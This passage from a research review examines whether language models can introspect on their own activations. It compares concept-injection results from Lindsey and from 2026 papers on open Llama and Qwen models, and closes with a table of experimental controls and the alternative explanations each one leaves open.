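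| What the experimenter did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed the concept through the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The researchers count this as a failure, because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. With the other wording, it performed near chance. Calling this a failure seems fair, though pure confusion wouldn't quite explain why Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for pushing prompts. The injections may have been more disruptive, since Llama detected something on 78% of injection trials and only 45% of prompt trials. A detector of unusual states would then respond to injections more often without distinguishing what caused those states.

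Two things limit how far this result applies to Lindsey's. First, the open models detected injections best in very early layers, such as layer 2 of Llama's 80, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through. An injection at layer 2 affects nearly all of the later processing, much as a change of wording would, so it may be harder to tell apart from a prompt. Second, the researchers accept that a model could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from, so confusing the source of a thought doesn't show that the model failed to notice it. They conclude that success with two kinds of trial doesn't establish such monitoring.

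Lindsey found some evidence that models can tell an injected concept from their input. He injected a concept such as "bread" while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models he tested did better than chance, and the most capable ones did best. So models don't just read injected concepts as extra words in the text. But Lindsey didn't test sentences that themselves push the model toward a concept, which are the kind that confused the open models.

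#### Noticing a concept and naming it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that naming the right concept does not show that a model has read the contents of its activations. An injected "bread" vector makes a model more likely to talk about bread whatever the question, so a model that has noticed something odd may name bread for that reason alone when asked what it was. The paper finds that models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying it, and that their guesses are not conceptually related to the injected concept. It compares this with an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

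*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) draws a more favourable conclusion from experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in its context, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in the middle layers that weakened toward the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%.

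The model's answers also contained information about which of nine concepts the team had injected. The amount rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits with the different prompting. The maximum for nine equally likely concepts is log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the higher figure is about a third of the possible information. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that this rules out generic noise. The result does show that the particular concept affected the answer, but a mere tendency to mention whatever concept the experimenter has strengthened would also produce that effect.

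Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how altered activations can affect a self-report without any monitoring. He wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if he also added a "bread" vector to the activations before the word. A simulation based on the text alone would reject "bread" both times, so injection rules out simulating a normal run. But the model still has the altered activations when it answers, and if it uses them to work out what it would have said, it may well arrive at "bread".

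### The controls compared

No single control removes every ordinary explanation, so a convincing experiment would have to combine several.

| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Another model trained on the same records | Learning from the records alone | Self-simulation, and faster learning from familiar representations |
| Near-copy of the target as observer | Most of the advantage from having similar weights | Very little room for any advantage |
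| Sibling with similar representations but different responses | Faster learning from familiar representations | Self-simulation |
| Observer that can run the target | Any advantage from self-simulation | Only questions that the output doesn't settle |
| Question about temperature, with other models judging the same text | Self-simulation and cues in the text | A record of how improbable the model's own words were |
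| Question about later reasoning, with the immediate answer as baseline | Simulating the immediate answer | Hedging, a prompt that improves the judgement, and general knowledge of how reasoning changes answers |
| Random planted weights | Common-sense guesses and simulating a single choice | Facts learned from the training choices, and evaluating one attribute at a time |
| Input-only baseline | Simple cues in the text | More complicated cues that the baseline misses |
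| Labels separated from meaning | Guessing the label from what the text means | The possibility that the model can report only other directions |
| Fixed output text | Changing activations by choosing different words | Effects of the scores that the model reads |
| Injected concept compared with no injection | Records, cues in the text, and simulating a normal run | Sensitivity to anything unusual, and a tendency to name the injected concept |
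| Injected concept compared with a pushing prompt | General sensitivity to anything unusual | A detector for typical traces of injection that doesn't represent the model's own states |
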